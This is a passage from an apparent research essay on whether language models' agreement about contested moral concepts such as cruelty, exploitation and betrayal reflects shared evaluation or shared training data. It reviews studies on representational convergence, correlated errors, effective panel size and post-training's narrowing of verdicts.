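Two models can be compared by the share of an item's nearest neighbours that they have in common. If a story about a sow in a crate has five nearest neighbours in each model, and three are the same, its score is 0.6. Huh and colleagues found that, across 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to one another. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, they also found that language models which predicted text better were more similar to vision models. They suggest that a network has fewer ways to do many tasks well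 than to do a few, so capable networks tend to end up with the same solution.

Even if this is right, models that agree about cruelty may not be converging on the truth about it. The case for a shared reality relies on images and text being at least partly separate records of the same things. A camera can record a sow's crate without anyone describing it, but no instrument records whether the crate is cruel, so a language model learns about that from what people write. Models that converge on the structure behind this writing would learn how people use the word "cruel", including where they disagree.

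*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four easily confused claims: that networks share some structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the next. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching structures don't show what the structures represent unless there is an independent way to determine that.

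Similarity scores can also be higher merely because the networks are bigger, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed. The paper corrects for this by comparing the real score with scores after random shuffling, which might pair the crate story in one model with a story about a promotion in the other. Any similarity that remains after shuffling cannot come from treating the same items alike. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) did not find the same agreement on how far apart the neighbours were.

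Two models might therefore agree that the crate is most like a battery cage and a puppy farm, but disagree about how much it is like either. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between capability and similarity holds for newer models if the image captions are clean and informative, but that language and vision models are still much less alike than models of the same kind. Some similarity between two language models is to be expected, especially if they learned from overlapping texts.

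### Similar representations, different answers

Even a high score doesn't mean that two models will give the same answer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from a table for each model that lists how similar the model's representations are for every pair of problems, after subtracting the average representation:

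CKA = Σ K·L / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

K and L are the entries for the same pair of problems in the two tables, and each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

Average CKA was 0.875 before the layer at which a model's eventual success or failure became detectable, and 0.274 after it. The models represented the problems similarly at first, then diverged as they worked towards an answer. Pairs of models that gave different answers scored slightly higher (0.951) than pairs that gave the same one (0.906). This difference may not mean much, because CKA can depend on how many items go into it, but it does show that pairs can score as high as 0.951 while giving different answers.

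Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so much of the similarity can come from the networks' design. None of the problems was a moral one, and even two models with similar representations of the factory would not obviously have to agree about whether it is exploitative.

### Moral features inside models

Other researchers have looked specifically for moral concepts. A common method is to average a model's representations of sentences about, say, betrayal and subtract the average for contrasting sentences. The result is a direction in the model's representation space, and researchers can measure how far a new text lies along it. To compare two directions, they use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

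Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, compared how 23 models represent opposite categories, using actions that crowd workers had labelled. Loyalty and betrayal pointed in largely opposite directions (average cosine −0.56), but care and harm did not (0.31). The similarity between care and harm may reflect shared subject matter, since comforting a hurt child and hurting a child both involve a child's pain. It need not mean that the models confuse kindness with cruelty. The models only roughly preserved people's sense of which actions were typical of a category, with a correlation that averaged 0.37 and never passed 0.55.

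Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in all seven of the models they examined before post-training, though loyalty was the weakest. They take this as a sign that models organise morality much as people do, but some of the directions separated real Reddit comments only slightly better than chance. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since a model can have a detectable direction for loyalty and still rank disloyal acts differently from people.

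Models' representations of different moral concepts may also overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that in three models from one laboratory, the directions for six moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The overlap could reflect a general sense of moral importance, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could also reflect emotional charge, since stories of betrayal and degradation are more upsetting than the neutral sentences they were compared with.

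*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes a study designed to separate moral judgment from other things that look like it. The study tested 14 small models from three families on 227 pairs of phrases in which a few words make one version better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about etiquette, a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs concerned prudence, taste, evidence, or things that are simply good or bad, such as a harvest. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

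The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that affected its verdict. They ran the worse phrase through the model, replaced the output of one attention head (a component that carries information between words) with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. The ten heads in each model that had earlier seemed most involved in moral judgment mattered about as much for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs that involve a norm, was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

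So these models seem to use much of the same processing to judge mocking a child and snubbing a host. They could still tell the standards apart. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they picked the standard that the human judges had chosen 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. This is a little like joining a description to a general sense of good and bad, although facts about small language models can't settle what "cruel" means in English.

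Liga and colleagues found that most of the features that separated moral phrases from neutral ones were responding to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They had extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's representations into recurring patterns. Nonsensical phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without "morally", even moral phrases barely activated them. Searching for a "cruelty feature" with prompts that contain the word "cruel" therefore risks finding a feature that only detects the word.

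Liga and colleagues studied how models complete short phrases rather than how they answer in a conversation. Outsiders can do this work only on models whose weights are public, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini. None of these studies checked whether the same features led two models to the same verdict on a disputed case.

### Understanding "cruel" without endorsing its use

Even if two models represented every case of cruelty in exactly the same way, they might not share an evaluation of cruelty.

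To predict human writing, a model needs to learn which acts people call cruel and what they tend to say next. It helps to represent keeping animals in crates as similar to keeping hens in battery cages, and to associate both with condemnation. But the model also has to predict what defenders of cockfighting write, so it needs to know which features of a cockfight critics find cruel and how defenders answer them. The same grouping of cases helps it predict both critics and defenders. A model could therefore learn this grouping without sharing the critics' evaluation, just as a historian can learn to predict whom an inquisitor would call a heretic, and understand why heresy seemed so terrible, without thinking heresy is wrong.

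In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that language models acquire concepts such as morality from the way a society uses them, even before developers train the models to behave well. On this view, a model's concept of fairness consists of its connections with other things, such as impartiality and reward for effort. Those connections might be enough for the model to understand the word, but they don't determine which of the many conflicting views in its training texts it will act on when it answers a user.

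If McDowell is right, a model that applies "cruel" well to new cases must have learned something about why people condemn cruel acts. But it could understand this without condemning those acts itself, so his argument does not show that the model shares people's evaluation.

An experiment by Li and colleagues gives some support to this distinction. They trained four models on 251,334 human judgments about actions, rewarding the models for giving the same verdicts as people. The models quickly learned to do this 69% to 78% of the time, but the similarity between their internal categories and people's hardly changed. Training can therefore change a model's verdicts considerably without making its internal categories much more like people's, although the models' representations may have changed in ways that this measure misses.

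Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether a representation affects what a model endorses. They added a moral direction to a model's internal numbers as it answered a questionnaire about its values. Adding the loyalty direction, for example, generally made the model rate loyalty as more important, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. After post-training, the effect of the same change more than tripled in Llama 3.1 8B but fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier size in the Qwen models. All of these models had directions for the same moral concepts before post-training, but post-training changed how strongly those directions influenced their answers.

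## Testing whether agreement comes from shared training

Five models that all call the factory exploitative may have learned that verdict from the same material, just as five newspapers may print the same agency report. Pretraining and post-training can each lead models to the same answer, even if the models never judge the case independently.

### How models come to give the same answer

The most obvious way shared training could produce agreement is through overlapping text. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, so several models may have learned from the same articles about sweatshops. If most of those articles call a low foreign wage exploitative, the models will tend to do so too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a hint of this in forecasting. Across five subject areas, the average errors of three models had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human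 forecasters from before ChatGPT's release. The models may have learned these error patterns from people's writing, though five data points are weak evidence.

Post-training can also lead models to similar verdicts if companies hire similar people to rate answers, give them similar instructions or reuse the same public collections of ratings. Raters who dislike harsh judgments, for instance, could teach several models to blame nobody.

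Models also learn from one another's output. A developer may use a stronger model to write training examples or grade answers, and machine-written text on the web can enter the next model's training data by accident. A verdict that one model gave for a bad reason can then spread to others.

Common ancestry is a fourth way models can come to agree, because developers often build several models from one earlier model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which handles images and seems to build on a text-only relative of the other. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99.8%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

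None of these routes rules out shared evaluation. People learn what cruelty is from parents, teachers and books, and two people who read the same books can each see why it is cruel to mock a crying child. But if one of them calls an act cruel, the other's agreement is weaker evidence that it is cruel than agreement from someone who read different books.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

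A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. Averaging the answers of n independent judges divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel is worth only

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models count as five independent judges if their correlation, r, is 0, and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.8, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

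Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models which of two answers was better. Spiro had three older models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The formula gives these results:

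| Judges | Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.08 | 5.8 |
| Nine models | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Which answer is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Will this event happen? | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how much the models' flaws have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answer 50% would therefore have identical, perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never learned from the same source.

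Even the ten people count as only about six independent judges. Kohli drew their answers at random from 100 people who had judged each item, so their errors are correlated only because some items mislead more people than others. Item difficulty must also explain some of the correlation among models, but apparently not most of it. When Kohli shuffled the models' errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard smaller models had found each item, and the correlation among six leading models barely changed.

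Using models from different companies did not lower the correlation much either. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

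These findings are consistent with agreement coming from shared training, but they don't show how training produces it. Hossain and colleagues tested one possibility by briefly training three small models on preferences. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of post-training.

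### What agreement is evidence for

A high correlation does not by itself show that models share training rather than an evaluation. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an agreement on the odds between the two explanations:

odds after the agreement = odds before × P(agreement if evaluation is shared) / P(agreement if training is shared)

Suppose someone gives each explanation a 50% chance, then learns that five models all called a case exploitative, though people split 55 to 45 on it. Their updated probabilities depend on how likely that agreement was under each explanation.

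| Chance of agreement if evaluation is shared | Chance of agreement if training is shared | Probability of shared evaluation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |

When both explanations make the agreement equally likely, even twenty such agreements would favour neither. But the agreement counts heavily against the idea that the models answer like five people picked at random, who would be unanimous on such a case only 7% of the time.

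The last row may be realistic for a contested concept. People disagree about the factory even when they look at the same features, because they weigh them differently. Five models that each weighed the features for themselves might well disagree too, while five that had learned from the same article would agree. A unanimous verdict would then make shared evaluation less likely. This calculation treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, although both can be partly true. Even so, a researcher needs tests for which they predict different results.

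### Counting shared wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so researchers usually look at whether models agree when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and another with 349 models answering 12,032 questions.

On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, each question had one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

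More accurate models were also more likely to share errors. On Helm, the statistical analysis implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, they would do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points, sharing a basic design about eight, and higher accuracy about five.

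Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different. That is plausible, but strong models also fail on different questions from weak ones. A weak model misses easy questions and may choose any wrong option. A strong model's few mistakes tend to be on questions with one especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Two strong models might therefore give the same wrong answer even if they had no training in common.

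*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts a correct answer. People on a graduate computing course asked three GPT-4.1 models hard science and mathematics questions, 50 times per question. The correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of them.

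Most of that audit concerns a model agreeing with itself, but Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each letter when it was wrong. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result, but with Claude Opus 4.7 the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

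Fifteen questions is a small sample, and some may have faulty answer keys. On one, all four models chose D although the answer key listed B. But Ding usefully allows for models' preferences for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time even after the options were reordered, and two models that both avoid D would agree more often for reasons unrelated to the question. A test of moral verdicts needs a similar allowance for any shared habit of answering "acceptable".

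### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Other researchers have tested whether models respond similarly to requests that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared numerical representations of the responses' meanings. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

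Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suggest that companies may share data sources or that text written by models may have contaminated the training data.

They also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings with scores from several kinds of models. The scores matched the averages less closely where the raters disagreed most. This suggests that models are least reliable as stand-ins for people on the items people disagree about. But some of the drop is probably statistical, because when raters split, their average tends to fall near the middle of the scale, and averages that are close together are harder to rank. The result also does not show that the models agreed with one another on those items, since it only compares models with people.

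Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute several of the paper's main claims. They repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and did not find two clusters. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, often alongside another image, and the other images formed a long tail that included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. In responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. This corrects the description of two clusters, but the original models' responses still varied little, since about 90% shared one metaphor. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was also among those with the least varied responses.

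Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for responses to unrelated requests, which average about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues treat as convergence. A smaller effect remains, because ordinary pairs of responses passed that mark two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

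Nobody knows how people would score. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, so the models may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The baseline problem also affects moral cases. An essay that condemns the factory and one that defends it would probably get a high similarity score, because both would discuss wages, consent and the lack of other work. Researchers should therefore compare the verdicts themselves.

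The critics also reject the conclusion that only better training can restore variety. Telling a model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés made its responses more varied, though it didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. So the models can produce less common images when asked, but it is still quite possible that training made the river their default.

### No answer key for disputed cases

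Researchers who counted shared errors had answer keys, trusted labels or known outcomes. There is no agreed answer to whether the factory is exploitative. Researchers can measure how often models agree on moral labels (three leading models agreed 91% of the time in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*), but they can't tell how often agreement on a disputed case is a shared mistake.

Using the majority's verdict as the answer key does not solve the problem. If people split 55 to 45 and five models all give the minority's verdict, the researcher would record five shared errors, but would record none if all five gave the majority's. The models' agreement needs just as much explanation in both cases.

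Average human ratings are not a much better baseline. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each score and found that the remainders were strongly correlated. But if the human rating is off, every model looks wrong in the same direction, which can itself produce a correlation. In a disputed moral case, nobody can say whether the models or the human raters are off.

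A researcher could count shared errors only on clear cases, where nearly everyone agrees that an act is cruel. Good models rarely make mistakes on these cases. The correlation between models' errors can also change with the material. For three Gemini models, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 on a general set of answers and 0.32 on a set about safety. A correlation measured on clear cases of cruelty might therefore be a poor guide to disputed ones.

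The alternative is to skip errors altogether and check whether agreement on disputed cases changes in the way that each explanation predicts.

| Test | Prediction of shared training | Prediction of shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and lineage | Related models agree more than unrelated ones | Equally capable models agree about as much, related or not |
| Training language | Models that learned from different languages give different verdicts | Verdicts match once the story states every relevant fact |
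| Newly invented cases | Agreement falls, or follows familiar wording | Agreement holds, and verdicts change together when a relevant fact changes |

Suppression of disagreement calls for a different comparison, between models before and after post-training.

### Comparing developers and lineages

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* tested models from six developers on 116 short stories about wrongdoing. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and the groups differed mainly in how severely they rated disloyalty. In one story about disloyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. If developers differ in this way, five models from one company should agree about a disputed betrayal more often than five from different companies.

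This clustering fits shared training, but the study could not establish which stage of training caused it. Its one guess about loyalty is that it often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. As most developers' models became more capable, their ratings also moved further from the human average, in much the same direction. Greater capability might have led the models to the same evaluation, or the companies might have adopted similar methods.

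Shared lineage explained less of the agreement in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), which grouped models by how they rated moral topics across many countries. Different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 were close together, as their lineage would suggest, but one group contained a Llama model, a Falcon model and GPT-NeoX, which come from different organisations.

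A fair test would match pairs of models for capability, since Kim and colleagues found that accuracy alone makes models more alike. It could then compare pairs that share an ancestor, pairs that share post-training data, and pairs that share neither. If related models agree much more on disputed cases, that is good evidence that shared training contributes to agreement. If they don't, shared training could still explain the agreement, because even unrelated models were trained on much of the same internet text.

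### Asking in nine languages

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether a model's moral verdicts depend on the language of the question. The idea was that people who live with corrupt officials may write about bribery more forgivingly, and that a model might learn that attitude along with their language. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable various acts were from 1 to 5 in nine languages, such as Danish and Bengali.

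In a first study, the stories named the institution and the problem openly, as in a question about paying an official informally for a permit. Ratings of these stories varied no more between languages than ratings of stories about private life, such as lying to a friend. Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

A second study added stories that left the state of the institution unclear. Their ratings varied more between languages than those of the private stories. The planned main comparison, between unclear and explicit stories, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Stories about betraying or exposing an organisation received lower acceptability ratings in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, which was one of the clearest patterns. But the differences were small. Even for the most variable of the unclear stories, the standard deviation between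 languages was about a third of a point.

Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose speakers live under more different institutions. Across all nine languages, the correlation was weak (0.16) and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee chose to exclude Chinese after seeing the data. Chinese and Danish answers were nearly the same, despite the largest institutional gap in the sample. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, judged the institutional stories in Mandarin more harshly than four American models did, which may reflect its developer's moderation rather than the language.

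Powdthavee's interpretation is that the models learned different moral outlooks from different languages, and that post-training hides them when a question openly mentions corruption. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the models could apply one standard throughout and differ only about the facts. When a story doesn't say whether the officials are honest, a reader has to guess, and a sensible guess in Danish may differ from one in Bengali. Once the story states the facts, the reader no longer has to guess.

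Similar judgments across languages are also weak evidence against shared training as the cause. The study changed the language of the question, but each model kept the same training, most of it in English. GPT-4o also produced most of the translations, which could have made the stories more alike than native ones would be. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models give different moral verdicts in different languages, but that the pattern of disagreement did not systematically depend on whether a dataset was originally English or Chinese. A stronger test would compare models trained almost entirely on different languages, using stories written by native speakers that state all the relevant facts.

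### Inventing new cases

If models agree about the factory because they have read similar discussions of sweatshops, they should agree less about a case that nobody has discussed. To test this, a researcher would write such a case after the models' training ended and keep it offline until the test.

New stories alone can't show whether agreement comes from shared training, because models that have all learned to side with whoever is poorer, for example, will do so even in stories they have never seen. A better test uses cases in which familiar wording suggests one verdict but the relevant facts support another.

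For example, a clothing factory in a poor district might pay $6 a day, but the workers own it, set their own hours and divide all the profits equally. The story sounds like a sweatshop, but no separate owner is taking advantage of anyone. In another story, a wealthy chess player will lose her career unless a tournament organiser sponsors her visa by Friday. Only he can do it in time, and he demands 90% of her winnings for the next ten years. He is using her weak position to take nearly all the gain, even though the story sounds nothing like a sweatshop.

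If several models condemn the workers' factory but not the organiser, they probably all associate exploitation with poverty and low wages. If they condemn the organiser but not the factory, and all become more lenient when a second sponsor offers fair terms, their agreement depends on facts that matter to exploitation. They may still have learned to use those facts from the same books, in which case five models would count as far fewer than five independent judges.

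## Testing whether training suppresses legitimate disagreement

Models may also agree because training removed the other verdicts from their answers. Take this possible betrayal:

*A hospital has falsified its death records. A clerk shows them to a nurse after she promises to tell nobody. She reports the hospital to the regulator without naming him, but the hospital works out who had the files and dismisses him.*

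One reader says the nurse betrayed the clerk, because he took a risk on the strength of her word and she broke it, even if she was right to. Another says she didn't, because a promise of secrecy can't oblige anyone to help hide deaths. Suppose 55 of 100 people say it was a betrayal and 45 say it wasn't, while a model calls it a betrayal every time. To show that the model suppresses a legitimate disagreement, a critic has to establish four things:

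1. People disagree about the case.
2. Their disagreement is reasonable.
3. The model has learned that people disagree.
4. Its ordinary answer leaves the disagreement out.

A critic who blames post-training for a model's one-sided answers also has to compare the model with the version from before post-training, since that version may have given one-sided answers too.

### When a disagreement is reasonable

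*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. It allows extra restrictions, for example for safety. Without them the definition is too broad, because large parts of many populations once thought it reasonable to beat servants.

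*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites research on language labelling in which most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguity, and little came from carelessness. But prejudice is systematic too, so a pattern in the disagreement also isn't enough to show that it is legitimate.

Some checks can filter out disagreement caused by misunderstanding or bias. A researcher can restate the facts and ask again, in case somebody thought the nurse had named the clerk. The researcher can also change the nurse's nationality. People who call her a traitor only when she is foreign are showing bias rather than a rival view of betrayal. Each side can also read the other's best argument. If readers who deny the betrayal still give weight to the broken promise, and the other side gives weight to the hidden deaths, the dispute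 looks like the kind Gallie described, in which a consideration matters to both sides without settling the question.

Someone still has to judge whether the surviving arguments are good, and a vote can't settle that. That judgment seems easy in the nurse's case. It would be harder if the 45 people held that nobody owes loyalty to a clerk.

### Asking for a verdict and a split

A researcher can test conditions 3 and 4, which concern the model, by asking it two questions in separate conversations. The first is what a user would ask, whether the nurse betrayed the clerk. The second is how many of 100 adults would say that she did. The table assumes that the true number is 55 and that the researcher asks the first question 20 times.

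| Replies to the user's question | Estimate for 100 adults | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Betrayal" 20 times, with no other view mentioned | 95 | Ignorance of the dispute |
| "Betrayal" 20 times, with no other view mentioned | 55 | Possible suppression |
| "Betrayal" 20 times, noting that many people disagree and explaining the choice | 55 | A judge who knows of the dispute and takes a side |
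| "Betrayal" 11 times and "no betrayal" 9 times, with no other view mentioned | 95 | An unstable verdict and ignorance of the dispute |

A researcher needs the text of the model's reply to tell whether training has suppressed disagreement or the model has simply taken a side. The two look identical in a yes-or-no answer, so the user's question has to be open. Even then, a reply that omits the other side is weak evidence of suppression, because people often give a plain answer to a plain question. The researcher can follow up by asking the model for the best argument on the other side. If it readily explains why the promise might not bind the nurse, users can still get that view by asking. The narrowing of views is more serious if the model refuses or gives a weak argument.

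The researcher should also check the model's estimates by including clear cases, such as a nurse who sells the clerk's name to the hospital. Otherwise, a model that answers "about half" to everything would seem well informed about the disputed nurse case. The researcher shouldn't expect precise estimates, since even the best model Hu and colleagues tested predicted people's answers only roughly. It would be enough for the model to put disputed cases between 30 and 70 percent and clear ones above 90 or below 10.

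Earlier studies have used similar pairs of questions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers usually matched but sometimes differed on statements such as "No one religion is the right path." A match is hard to interpret because the model may be repeating the majority view or treating its own view as universal. The yes-or-no format also hides whether the model expects 55% or 95% of people to agree.

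*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to betrayal. It asked models whether reporting someone for wrongdoing would be right, whether people would do it, and whether the models themselves would decide to do it. The models' predictions matched human annotators' decisions well overall, although the annotators were unanimous in only 61% of cases. But predicting what people would do is different from predicting what they would call a betrayal. For example, someone might expect most nurses to keep quiet about wrongdoing and still think they all should report it.

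As *BehaviorBench* found, models can often describe how opinion is split more accurately than their own answers reproduce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When the model answered each question as 100 different people, described by age, race, party and so on, the proportions giving each answer were 0.46 away from the real ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. When it estimated the proportions directly, the distance was 0.22.

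The same experiments show why this gap doesn't prove suppression. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of its answers when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. Post-trained models tend to settle on one answer even when no values are at stake. Twenty identical verdicts about the nurse could come from that same tendency, so the critic needs evidence about the content of the replies as well as how often they repeat.

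### How training could narrow the answers

The simplest way training can suppress legitimate disagreement is through majority labels. If developers record only "betrayal" for the nurse's case, they train the model towards complete confidence in a verdict that 45 of 100 people reject.

Preference training can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. In this kind of training, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard result for a model that training has fully optimised:

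new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

A larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either verdict on the nurse, and raters prefer "betrayal" 55 times out of 100. The usual reward model sets the gap between the two answers' rewards to the logarithm of the raters' odds, here ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, the odds of "betrayal" after training are e^(10 × 0.2) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the model says "betrayal" 88% of the time. With β at 20, that rises to 98%. A real run is messier because raters also respond to length, tone and other features.

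Raters' preferences can narrow the range of answers further. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive replies, which works against replies that set out several views. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews research reporting that annotators also favour replies the model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the larger sample would contain the same preference for conventional replies.

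### Written principles and ambiguity collapse

Developers also train models with written principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of rules, such as a rule to prefer the less harmful reply. Applying that rule requires a decision about what counts as harmful. If the nurse's case came up in such training, the model might treat either the clerk's lost job or the deaths that the hospital hid as the harm.

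In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meaning. Their definition covers words with several senses and words with vague boundaries, but excludes words whose context leaves only one sensible reading.

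They describe risks at three levels. In the process, people lose the chance to think the question through, get better at such questions, and have a say in what the word means. In the output, users see fewer interpretations or mistake the model's value judgment for a neutral description. Across the ecosystem, one interpretation spreads through many systems and documents until it becomes the default. If a hospital's managers asked a chatbot whether the nurse had betrayed a colleague and copied "yes" into her file, later readers might take the word as a finding of fact.

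Constitutional AI is the most relevant example for contested moral terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and others in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios. The models often reached different verdicts, and on a principle about benefiting humanity they disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. The experimenters wanted to tighten the rules until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the different verdicts may all be defensible, and that unanimity would be more worrying because it would make a contested choice look like the only correct reading.

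The warning is fair, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure a rate of collapse. It also sees the same problem whether models agree or disagree, so agreement among models can't count for or against its argument. The evidence has to come from people. If people reasonably read a principle in three ways and every model applies the same one, the models are missing two reasonable readings. The 85% figure suggests that different models don't always read the same written principles in the same way.

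Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. They also mention a judge in Washington who, in an animal-cruelty case, asked a model if it harms a dog to spend more than an hour shut in a car when the temperature is 98 degrees. That question is mostly about what heat does to dogs. If the judge had asked whether it was cruel, the model would also have had to decide whether an owner who forgot the dog can be cruel, which people disagree about.

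### Models before and after post-training

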